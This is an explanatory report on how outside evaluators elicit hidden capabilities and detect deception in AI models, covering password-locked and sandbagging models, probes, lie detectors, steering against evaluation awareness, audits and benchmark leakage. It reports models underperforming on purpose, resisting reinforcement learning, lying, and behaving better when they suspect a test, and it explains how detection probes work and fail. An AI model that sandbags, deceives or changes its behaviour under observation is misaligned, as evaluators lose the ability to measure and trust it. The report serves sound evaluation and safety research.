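*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods on models of this kind. Some had only a password lock. Others were also "circuit-broken", which means that further training had disrupted their internal activity whenever the password was missing, to make the ability harder to recover. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning both recovered hidden abilities on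 multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. Only fine-tuning worked on a coding task, and *The Elicitation Game* recommended it.

Later work on the same test models complicates that advice. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two prompting methods and two kinds of fine-tuning on four of these models, all built from Mistral models. "Instruct" versions were trained to follow instructions, unlike "base" versions. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly.

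| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |

Guessing would score about 25 percent, and a locked model can score lower because it was trained to answer wrongly. A prompting method did best on three of the four models, and fine-tuning did best on the fourth. This conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems to, because Niyigaba and colleagues used only a small number of training examples, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Still, an evaluator with little data shouldn't assume that fine-tuning will beat a good prompt.

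Le and colleagues overturned the study's negative result on steering for multiple-choice questions. A different form of steering recovered 94 and 99 percent of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on two of the study's Mistral models, but only 44 percent on a Gemma model. The method failed on a circuit-broken model. They also recovered hidden coding ability, but in models they had locked themselves, so they didn't retest the original coding result.

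*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a more adversarial experiment. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to identify the underperforming ones. Prompting was unreliable. Fine-tuning on one correct example of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model, but training on other tasks did not. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking one ability often unlocked others too. The results may differ because the people who trained the newer models were trying to defeat the evaluators. Builders should therefore prepare training examples for each ability they want to measure.

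Fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so the second team couldn't treat a higher score as proof that a model had been deliberately underperforming. Even with training allowed, it classified only two of the five models correctly. This matters less if users can fine-tune the model, because they can get the same improvement, and the higher score is the relevant one whether training revealed the ability or taught it. If users can only chat with the model, the higher score may overstate what any of them could get it to do.

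### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. They removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

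Refusals alone would have made tests of the released version misleading. On one biology test, that version scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning the model passed the human expert baseline. The gains were smaller on tests where refusals mattered less. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference, and most remaining failures reflected the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as giving up too early.

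Overall, the fine-tuned models did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger threshold. They were slightly better than existing open models at some biology tasks. These findings contributed to the decision to release. The comparison has gaps, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open models and used fairly simple scaffolds. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with models that are already public, since successive releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

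Before gpt-oss was released, only OpenAI could build and run this test in full, because it had the unpublished weights, its own most effective training methods and staff who knew how to use them. Even so, it worked out the method on a proxy, its o4-mini model, before applying it to gpt-oss. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, first saw a draft with preliminary results from fine-tuning o4-mini.

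METR's review shows that outsiders can improve an evaluation without doing the training themselves. METR worked from the draft, a description of the training data and transcripts of the tests on o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table adds up to eight. The changes included data closer to an important biology test and a separate measurement of refusals.

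The conditions were restrictive, however. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. It didn't ask METR whether the model would be dangerous in the hands of someone with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or whether to release the model. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, gave OpenAI the right to approve its report, and removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had internal thresholds for biological danger but wouldn't say what they were. Readers can therefore judge OpenAI's testing better than how it decided that the results were acceptable.

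### Why fine-tuning doesn't give a firm upper limit

A low score after fine-tuning is better evidence of safety than a low score after prompting, but it isn't proof. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two reasons for doubt.

Real attackers may be better at retraining the model than the test team. The team's result is a credible limit on what attackers could do if the team has at least as much skill and labour as the attackers it represents. For example, a hundred full-time contractors might reasonably represent lone terrorists. With a closed model on secure servers, evaluators can repeat the test as training methods improve, and the developer can respond if the model becomes more dangerous. With open weights, later attackers can use anything the research community has invented since the release, and Redwood Research doubts that any test team can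 represent the whole community. Stolen weights raise the same problem. A pre-release result for gpt-oss is therefore evidence only of what people could do with the training methods of 2025, and doesn't cover what they could do with the same weights years later.

The other reason is that the model may underperform on purpose, and training may fail to stop it. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for the final score. If the model underperforms on only one of the last five, training will never have corrected that behavior. Human-written examples can also teach a model to work as a person would, when its own method is more effective. Reinforcement learning avoids that problem but can reward a good approach only if the model tries it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid the approaches that would earn rewards.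 Those models resisted reinforcement learning, but supervised training on examples quickly recovered the abilities.

Redwood Research suggests that people could propose approaches for the model to try, then check that it follows them. It also supports testing elicitation methods on models trained for that purpose, but warns that a model deliberately trained to underperform may behave differently from one that learned to do so on its own. Such tests also can't show whether a method recovers abilities that nobody knows how to bring out.

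Ordinary variation between training runs is a more immediate problem. When Niyigaba and colleagues instructed the model Qwen3-32B to answer wrongly, five worked examples in the prompt brought it to 73 percent on a general knowledge test. Fine-tuning all its weights on four examples brought it to an average of 64 percent, give or take 19 points from run to run. An evaluator who trained it only once could have reported a score far from that average. Evaluators should try both prompting and fine-tuning, repeat the training several times, and leave a margin between the best result and the level they would consider dangerous.

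### Security objections to fine-tuning access

Charnock and colleagues list the main reasons companies have to refuse outsiders this access. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model may end up with a dangerous version of it, along with data and techniques that would help an attacker if they leaked. A dishonest evaluator could misuse the model directly. Deeper access could help someone reconstruct parts of the model's design or even its weights. Supervising the access also takes staff time.

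Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can let evaluators train a model through an interface, or on site, without the weights leaving the company's servers. Companies can also set accounts to expire automatically, log what each person does, and give each evaluator only the access their task requires. Confidentiality agreements add a legal deterrent, and a dedicated contact person reduces the burden on other staff. The researchers think these measures, many of them routine in other industries, can probably make the risks manageable.

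The measures seem to protect the weights better than they contain what the test produces. A company can delete a fine-tuned model after the test, but an evaluator will still remember which data worked. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private and published only an outline of the training, and outside evaluators would have to take the same precautions.

The case for refusing to let evaluators train the model also depends on how the developer will offer it. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the need to keep them secret is a poor reason to stop trusted evaluators from training the model a few weeks earlier. If it already sells fine-tuning, evaluators who use the same service learn little that a customer couldn't. The objection is strongest when the weights are closed and only a thief could retrain them, because each additional person with access may make theft easier.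 In that case, it may be better for outsiders to develop a training recipe on an open model and for the developer to apply it, provided the outsiders can see enough of the training and results to check that the developer made a serious attempt.

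## Which evaluations need a model's internals, and can the work be carried from one model to another?

Evaluators who don't want to retrain a model may still need access to its internals, mainly when its outputs could mislead them. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) gave simulated auditors different amounts of access in three tasks and measured how well they did.

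In one task, auditors estimated how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people. Seeing the classifier's internals reduced their average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Making more queries usually helped more, because the outputs already contain what the auditor wants to know. In another task, auditors tried to catch a developer who secretly reports the model's answer to a different input. They did no better than chance when they saw only the final yes-or-no outputs, however many queries they made, but they improved as they saw more of the internals. The reasoning should carry over to frontier models, but the numbers won't, because these classifiers were tiny. For detecting lies by language models, the text alone gave useful evidence and the internals gave more.

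Some evaluations that use a model's internals need access to only part of the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts techniques by the access they require. Evaluators can fit probes and steer the model's behaviour with access to a single layer, which counts as grey-box access. They need white-box access to trace how a behaviour arises across the whole network.

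Evaluators need the target model's internals both to build and to run tests that use probes or steering. Other tests require deep access to some model while evaluators build and check them, but running them on the target requires little more than the ability to send it messages.

### How to make a deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published a recipe in 2025 for probes that detect deception from a model's activations. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reimplemented it at the UK AI Security Institute, in these steps:

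1. **Collect labelled examples.** Builders take simple factual statements and pair them with instructions that tell the model either to be honest or to deceive. They cut the last five words off each statement, presumably so that the probe can't just learn to tell true statements from false ones.
2. **Record activations.** They run each example through the model and save its activations at one layer for the last five tokens. Each recording is a long list of numbers.
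3. **Fit a classifier.** In a simple version, the score is s = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low.
4. **Set a threshold.** They collect the model's answers to ordinary requests, average the score over each answer, and choose the threshold that flags 1 percent of those answers.

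To run the probe, evaluators record the target's activations at the same layer during the real test and compare the average score with the threshold.

A fitted probe works only with the model it was fitted to, because w has meaning only in relation to that model's h. If the 2,000th number in h rises when one model is about to deceive, the 2,000th number in another model's h probably tracks something else, and that h may have a different length. Cooney and colleagues therefore fitted new detectors for every model, including several versions of the same model that they had fine-tuned to behave in different ways.

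The statements, the instructions, the code and the rule for setting the threshold can all be reused, but some of the data needs rechecking for each new model. A false answer could be a mistake rather than a lie, so Cooney and colleagues kept only those of their own test questions that the particular model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Builders can write such questions without access to the target model, but they need it to select which ones to keep.

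Developers may not have to reveal much of a model's internals for lie detection. Goyal and colleagues measured lie detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On four open models, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More labelled transcripts could make up for some of the missing access. Average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

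### How well deception probes work

Apollo Research reported that its probe caught 96 percent of deceptive answers in a role-playing test while flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary answers, instead of first computing a score for each answer, as the published method describes. With the corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive answers.

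Even with those results, most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, the probe would catch about 73 of them and also flag about 1,000 honest answers, so only about 7 percent of its alarms would be right. Evaluators could still use it to choose which transcripts to read.

Apollo tested its probe realistically. It trained the probe on models instructed to deceive, then tested it on models that deceived without being told to, for example about insider trading (*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, 2026). Cooney and colleagues later used broader data, with 64 prompts that give a model varied reasons to lie, such as pressure or a role to play, and 64 that encourage honesty. Across the open models they tested, probes trained with Apollo's method reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.84, which is the average of the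 share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Probes trained on more varied examples of deception had a slightly lower median of 0.81.

Another approach is to build a separate probe for each type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe built for a type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Several types were easy to detect with many of the probes, so the probes may partly pick up the same general signal of deceptive intent.

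Kinds of lies that the builders didn't anticipate are a bigger problem. When Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on new kinds, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing. Adding more examples of the original kind of lie usually made the results on new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes then fit one situation too closely. A builder should therefore keep whole categories of lies out of the fitting data and test on them, because a random split of similar examples would have shown 0.99 and missed the drop.

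### Evaluation awareness and steering

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a particular problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Some models state this suspicion in their written reasoning, where an evaluator with access to the reasoning can see it. Others may suspect a test without writing it down.

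Anthropic looked for signs of awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning and in its internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that these signs appeared in the written reasoning at a rate of 0.8 percent, and in the internals but not in the writing at a rate of 6.5 percent. To examine the internals, Anthropic used probes fitted on contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that turns activations into text. An evaluator with only the written reasoning would have missed most of the cases that these tools found.

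Finding that a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show that the suspicion changes its behaviour. To test that, researchers have to alter the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of the model o3. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such thoughts in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An interface that lets evaluators rewrite the reasoning and have the model continue would be enough for this experiment, without access to weights or activations. Ordinary customers don't have such an interface.

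Steering changes a model's activations directly, so it can affect suspicions of being tested that the model never writes down. In a common version, researchers collect pairs of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use. They record the activations for each and calculate the average difference, v. During the evaluation, they replace the model's activations h with h − αv, where α sets the strength. If α is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the model's answers become incoherent. As with probes, the prompts can be reused on another model, but v and α can't.

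Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in this general way, suppressing internal representations related to evaluation awareness. According to Apollo Research's summary, certain forms of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. The models would therefore have looked somewhat better behaved in an ordinary test than they did with those representations suppressed.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found that steering along a direction that a probe uses to detect deception does not always control the deception. The same may be true of evaluation awareness, so evaluators have to check on the target model itself that steering reduces it. They should also steer in a random direction by the same amount for comparison, because almost any disturbance might change a model's behaviour.

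Anthropic's newest tools depend even more heavily on the target model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the target to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words alone. If the reconstruction is good, the words must have carried information about the activation. Before Opus 4.6 was released, the tools revealed evaluation awareness that the model hadn't stated in its output. Building them requires the target's weights and substantial training. Anthropic has published the training code and finished versions for popular open models, so outsiders can practise the method, but they can't apply it to a closed model on their own. The training also doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so evaluators need other evidence before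 relying on a description.

### The argument over white-box access

Apollo Research and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, published a case for deeper access in May 2026. They argue that models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test, that evaluators can see only part of this in the models' written reasoning, and that more capable models will probably conceal it better. Evaluators without access to internals may therefore soon be unable to support strong claims that a model won't escape human control.

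Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have at least the model's raw written reasoning, its activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If the developer uses steering in its own tests, Apollo also wants outside evaluators to have a version they can steer. More generally, it wants them to have the same kinds of access as the developer's internal evaluators unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

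Evaluation awareness is a reason to doubt low scores on tests of dangerous abilities and good results on tests of behaviour, but not high scores on tests of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the simulated network in every run of the UK institute's Zero Energy test, which shows it can do so whether or not it suspected a test. Apollo Research therefore goes too far in writing that, without deeper access, evaluators must assume evaluation awareness "materially affects the results of any evaluation".

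A company might reply that the tools are too immature to justify the security risk. Anthropic's own interpretability team partly supports this. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted from trying to fully explain how models work towards research that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood".

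The same Anthropic update supports Apollo Research's main premise. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that work on monitoring models' internals has become more urgent.

These tools are immature, which limits what evaluators can conclude from them. A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence of honesty, and bad behaviour under steering might come from the steering itself. But immaturity is a much weaker reason to deny access, because outsiders can't find out how well the tools work on frontier models without trying them there. The case for equal access is stronger when a company cites steered tests as evidence that its model is safe, because nobody else can repeat those tests with an ordinary account.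 Apollo Research tests models for a living and would benefit from deeper access, but that doesn't affect this argument.

### A lie detector that needs only yes-or-no answers

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a lie detector that needs little access to run. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, they guessed that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently. They wrote 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some are about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), some are factual, and some have no right answer, including one in an invented language. The evaluator asks each question separately, each time from the point just after the suspected lie. A simple classifier then turns the 48 answers into a probability that the model lied.

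The researchers collected 2,560 answers from GPT-3.5, half of them lies they had instructed it to tell. They fitted the classifier on 1,792 of these and kept the rest for testing. All of this took only black-box access. To check that the detector would also catch models that lie without instructions, they fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 and of two open LLaMA models to lie. This check took deeper access than using the detector does. They applied the same classifier to everything in the table without refitting it.

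| What the detector was tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, four versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B, instructed to lie | 0.88 |
| Vicuna-7B, instructed to lie | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-30B, four versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, five versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| Role-plays with a motive to lie, such as selling a faulty product | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |

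These are impressive results for a classifier fitted on one model, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why it transfers so well. But it failed on one version of LLaMA-7B, and an evaluator could not have predicted that from the other four. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers raised the score in the last row to 0.74, so a little grey-box access would have helped.

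AUROC measures whether lies score higher than honest answers, but an evaluator also has to decide what score counts as a lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that some of their tests would have needed a different threshold, and setting one requires examples known to be lies or honest answers. A detector can therefore rank a new model's answers correctly and still misjudge most of them until someone adjusts the threshold for that model.

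Later work has been less favourable. Cooney and colleagues cite Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest answers from open models, on which both this method and Apollo's probe were close to chance in many settings. In their own tests, they used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and refitted the classifier for each model. It did as well as Apollo's probe on lies induced by prompts, but on models trained to lie its balanced accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. Because they had refitted it, a failure to transfer between models can't explain the result. The detector seems to have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which other kinds of lying don't produce.

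### Checking a test on models with known behaviour

As with elicitation methods, builders have to check tests for hidden behaviour on models known to have that behaviour, and they usually have to make those models themselves. This requires full training access to a model, though not necessarily the target, and the test itself may not need such access.

Cooney and colleagues made 13 of these purpose-trained test models from two open Qwen models. One kind deliberately does badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages. Another assumes that the user is a woman and denies having any idea of the user's gender. For each behaviour, they wrote an instruction describing it and generated about 2,000 questions. They collected the model's answers with the instruction in place and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned the model on the corrected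 answers, so that it would behave that way without being told to.

They tried four detectors on the finished models. One was a new probe, Did-You-Lie, which reads the activations as the model answers a question about whether it has just lied. The table gives median balanced accuracy.

| Detector | What it uses | Lies induced by prompts | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
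| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations during a follow-up answer | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the written reasoning and the answer, scored 0.82 on the trained models. It needs the least access to the target and did best, partly because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The judge looks for that same evidence, so it would probably do worse on a model whose written reasoning doesn't show the belief.

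The researchers also ran the gender test with the original instruction instead of fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe did well, scoring 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. The other two detectors in the table did badly even with the instruction, which suggests that they can't detect this style of lying at all. A builder who had checked any of the three only on prompted lies would have thought it ready to use.

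Test models can mislead builders too. A model may have learned to give certain wrong answers without any internal sign of knowing they are wrong. If so, a lie detector that doesn't flag these answers is right, but the builders will count it as a failure. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of test models, including the password-locked models used in research such as *The Elicitation Game*, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For example, an earlier model trained to believe that its user was female assumed a male user in 23 percent of cases where gender mattered only indirectly. Of the newer models, one Qwen version showed the trained belief in 60 percent of such cases and the other in 78 percent.

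Builders can't remove this problem completely. To prove that a test model is lying, they need another way to establish what it believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. They can therefore only make test models whose lies someone can already detect in at least some setting, and the dangerous lies may be the ones that nobody can detect.

The result also depends on how builders train the behaviour into the test model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. The behaviour was easier to expose in models that had learned it from made-up documents than in models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour. It was also harder to expose in models that were better trained not to confess. A score on one kind of test model may therefore be a poor guide to scores on another,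 and builders should use several kinds.

Another option is to use models that already withhold information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested lie detectors on censored open models, including Qwen3-32B. Asking the model to classify its own answer worked well, and probes were an alternative that needed less compute. By contrast, when Pacchiardi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly whether it had lied, it never answered that it had. Censored models provide a realistic test, but only on the topics their developers chose to censor.

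### Audits in which teams had different access

In 2025, Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and had teams try to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the system that rates a model's answers during training. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while a team that could only send the model messages didn't.

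This is the best-known evidence that auditors need deeper access, but it doesn't show which part of the access mattered. A team might have found the objective by searching the training data without using the weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer evidence that the internals can be enough. They used an automated test in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with tools that turn activations into text did better than agents without them, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

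In the UK institute's audit for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, one team worked in two phases, with more access in the second. Taylor and colleagues gave the team 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which it could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. The team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not.

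The people who made the models had planned for this. They trained the underperforming models to imitate a real, weaker model, so that the mistakes looked natural. They also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, which made honest models look suspicious and set off the probes. The probes correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model across many tasks, but the team had trouble deciding when to trust them.

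In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It found the underperforming model it had missed, bringing its total to two out of five. It would have matched that total by labelling every model as underperforming without testing any. Because the same team did both phases, this small improvement may have come partly from the extra time.

In a trial round with simpler models, transcripts and prompts had mostly been enough, though one underperforming model went undetected. So how much access auditors need depends on how hard someone has tried to fool them. A developer could hide a behaviour using the same methods as the institute's model-makers. Bad behaviour that a model developed by accident might be easier to catch, especially if the model's written reasoning mentions it.

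### What a proxy model can show about a closed frontier model

Outsiders who want to build a probe for a closed model have to practise on an open one. There they can find faults in the code, learn roughly how many examples they need, and see which kinds of lies the probe misses. Experiments that compare levels of access also need open models, because to measure what each level adds, the researcher must have every level and know the right answer.

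Some evidence suggests that a recipe will keep working on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested their four detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and all four tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. However, they tested only lies induced by prompts, and nobody has shown the same trend for lies that come from training. The few results on closed models are less encouraging. Cooney and colleagues cite one study in which probes like Apollo's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

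The average trend is also a poor guide to any one model. The Did-You-Lie probe, refitted each time, had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B but 0.68 on Gemma 4 31B, a model of similar size. It scored 0.73 on the far larger Kimi K2.6. An earlier version of the same model was a better guide:

| Earlier version | Score | Later version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.93 | Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.88 |
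| GLM-5 | 0.90 | GLM-5.1 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | Kimi K2.6 | 0.73 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.74 | MiniMax M2.7 | 0.84 |

The earlier version of a closed frontier model is usually closed too, so the developer has a much better proxy than anyone outside the company.

A proxy model can't show whether the target model is deceptive or recognises tests. Even knowing how the developer trained the target isn't enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the same data and training method can produce models that differ in ways the method doesn't determine, so evaluators need access to the trained model itself. A clean result on an open model is therefore no evidence that a closed one is honest.

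A failure on a proxy is better evidence about the test than about the target. If a probe can't catch lies that the builders put into an open model, they have little reason to trust it when it flags nothing on a closed one, even though it might work better there. If it does catch them, someone with access to the target's activations, such as company staff or an embedded evaluator, still has to refit it, set the threshold using the target's ordinary answers, and test it on kinds of lies that weren't in the fitting data.

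## Can one organisation build an evaluation and another run it without exposing the test or the model?

An organisation that builds a test using proxies still needs it run on the target model. It can give the finished test to the model's developer, get access to the model from the developer, or run the test with the developer on a protected computer that hides each side's material from the other. Giving the developer the test exposes the questions, and getting access to the model usually does too, because the questions pass through the developer's servers. The protected computer comes closest to hiding both the test and the model, but organisations have used it only in small trials.

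| Arrangement | Who sees the tasks | Who sees inside the model | Who tunes the elicitation | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the builder's test | Both | Developer | Developer | The developer, by training on the tasks or choosing which run to report |
| Builder uses the model through the developer's interface | Builder, and the developer if it keeps logs | Developer | Builder | The developer, by keeping the tasks or supplying a different version; the builder, by misusing the model |
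| Builder receives a copy of the weights | Builder | Both | Builder | The builder, by copying the model or letting it leak |
| Both use a protected computer | Builder | Developer | Builder, using code that both have approved | The developer, by supplying a different version; either side, if it can defeat the protection |

A developer that cheated would want a high score on a mathematics benchmark and usually a low one on a test of weapons knowledge. It could get the low score by training the model to refuse those particular questions, or just by making little effort to elicit good answers.

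### Why both sides have something to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the privacy problem using sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if P_M and R_E overlap, and it is mutual if P_E and R_M also overlap.

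P_M ∩ R_E can include activations, training details and a version of the model without safeguards. Evaluators may want any of these, and developers have commercial and security reasons to withhold them all. The other overlap can include the evaluators' prompts. A developer does not need to know the questions in a chemistry test, but it does want assurance that the evaluators are staying within the agreed limits, especially if it has lent them a version without safeguards, and reading their prompts is the simplest way to check.

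A leaked test can give a false score even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a model could answer 60 percent of the 50 scored questions in the imaginary chemistry test without a leak, but 20 of the questions were in its training data with their answers. It gets those 20 right from memory and about 18 of the other 30, so it scores 76 percent. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models.

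Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the cars' software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when outsiders are testing its model and controls the model throughout.

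Some developers promise certain customers not to retain any data. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether evaluators get this promise, or whether anyone could verify it. The builders of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of them, up from a previous best of 2.0 percent. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, reportedly without knowing of OpenAI's involvement.

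Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out its terms with OpenAI in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had both the problems and their solutions. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but it had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with the contributors.

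In a comment quoted in the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch also said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. Another post, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, argues that a company could keep such a promise and still have plenty of ways to gain an advantage. For example, it could use the problems to check a second model that grades steps of reasoning, then use that grader in training. More simply, it could try ten training methods and keep the one that does best on FrontierMath. No problem would enter the training data, but the final score would still be too high, as it is when evaluators tune prompts on the questions they score.

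There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either. When Epoch tested the released o3, the model scored lower than OpenAI had announced. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* attributes the higher figure to a version that used more computing power. That explanation is likely, but Epoch took no part in OpenAI's run, so Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* can only list possible reasons for the gap.

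Epoch's remedy was a held-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own the statements, so the company would have seen the problems. This is fair, since a company with the statements can pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch later withheld more. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI lacks the solutions to 53 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it has neither the statements nor the solutions for 20 of the 48.

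The table compares how OpenAI's models did on the problems OpenAI has in full and on the held-out problems. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

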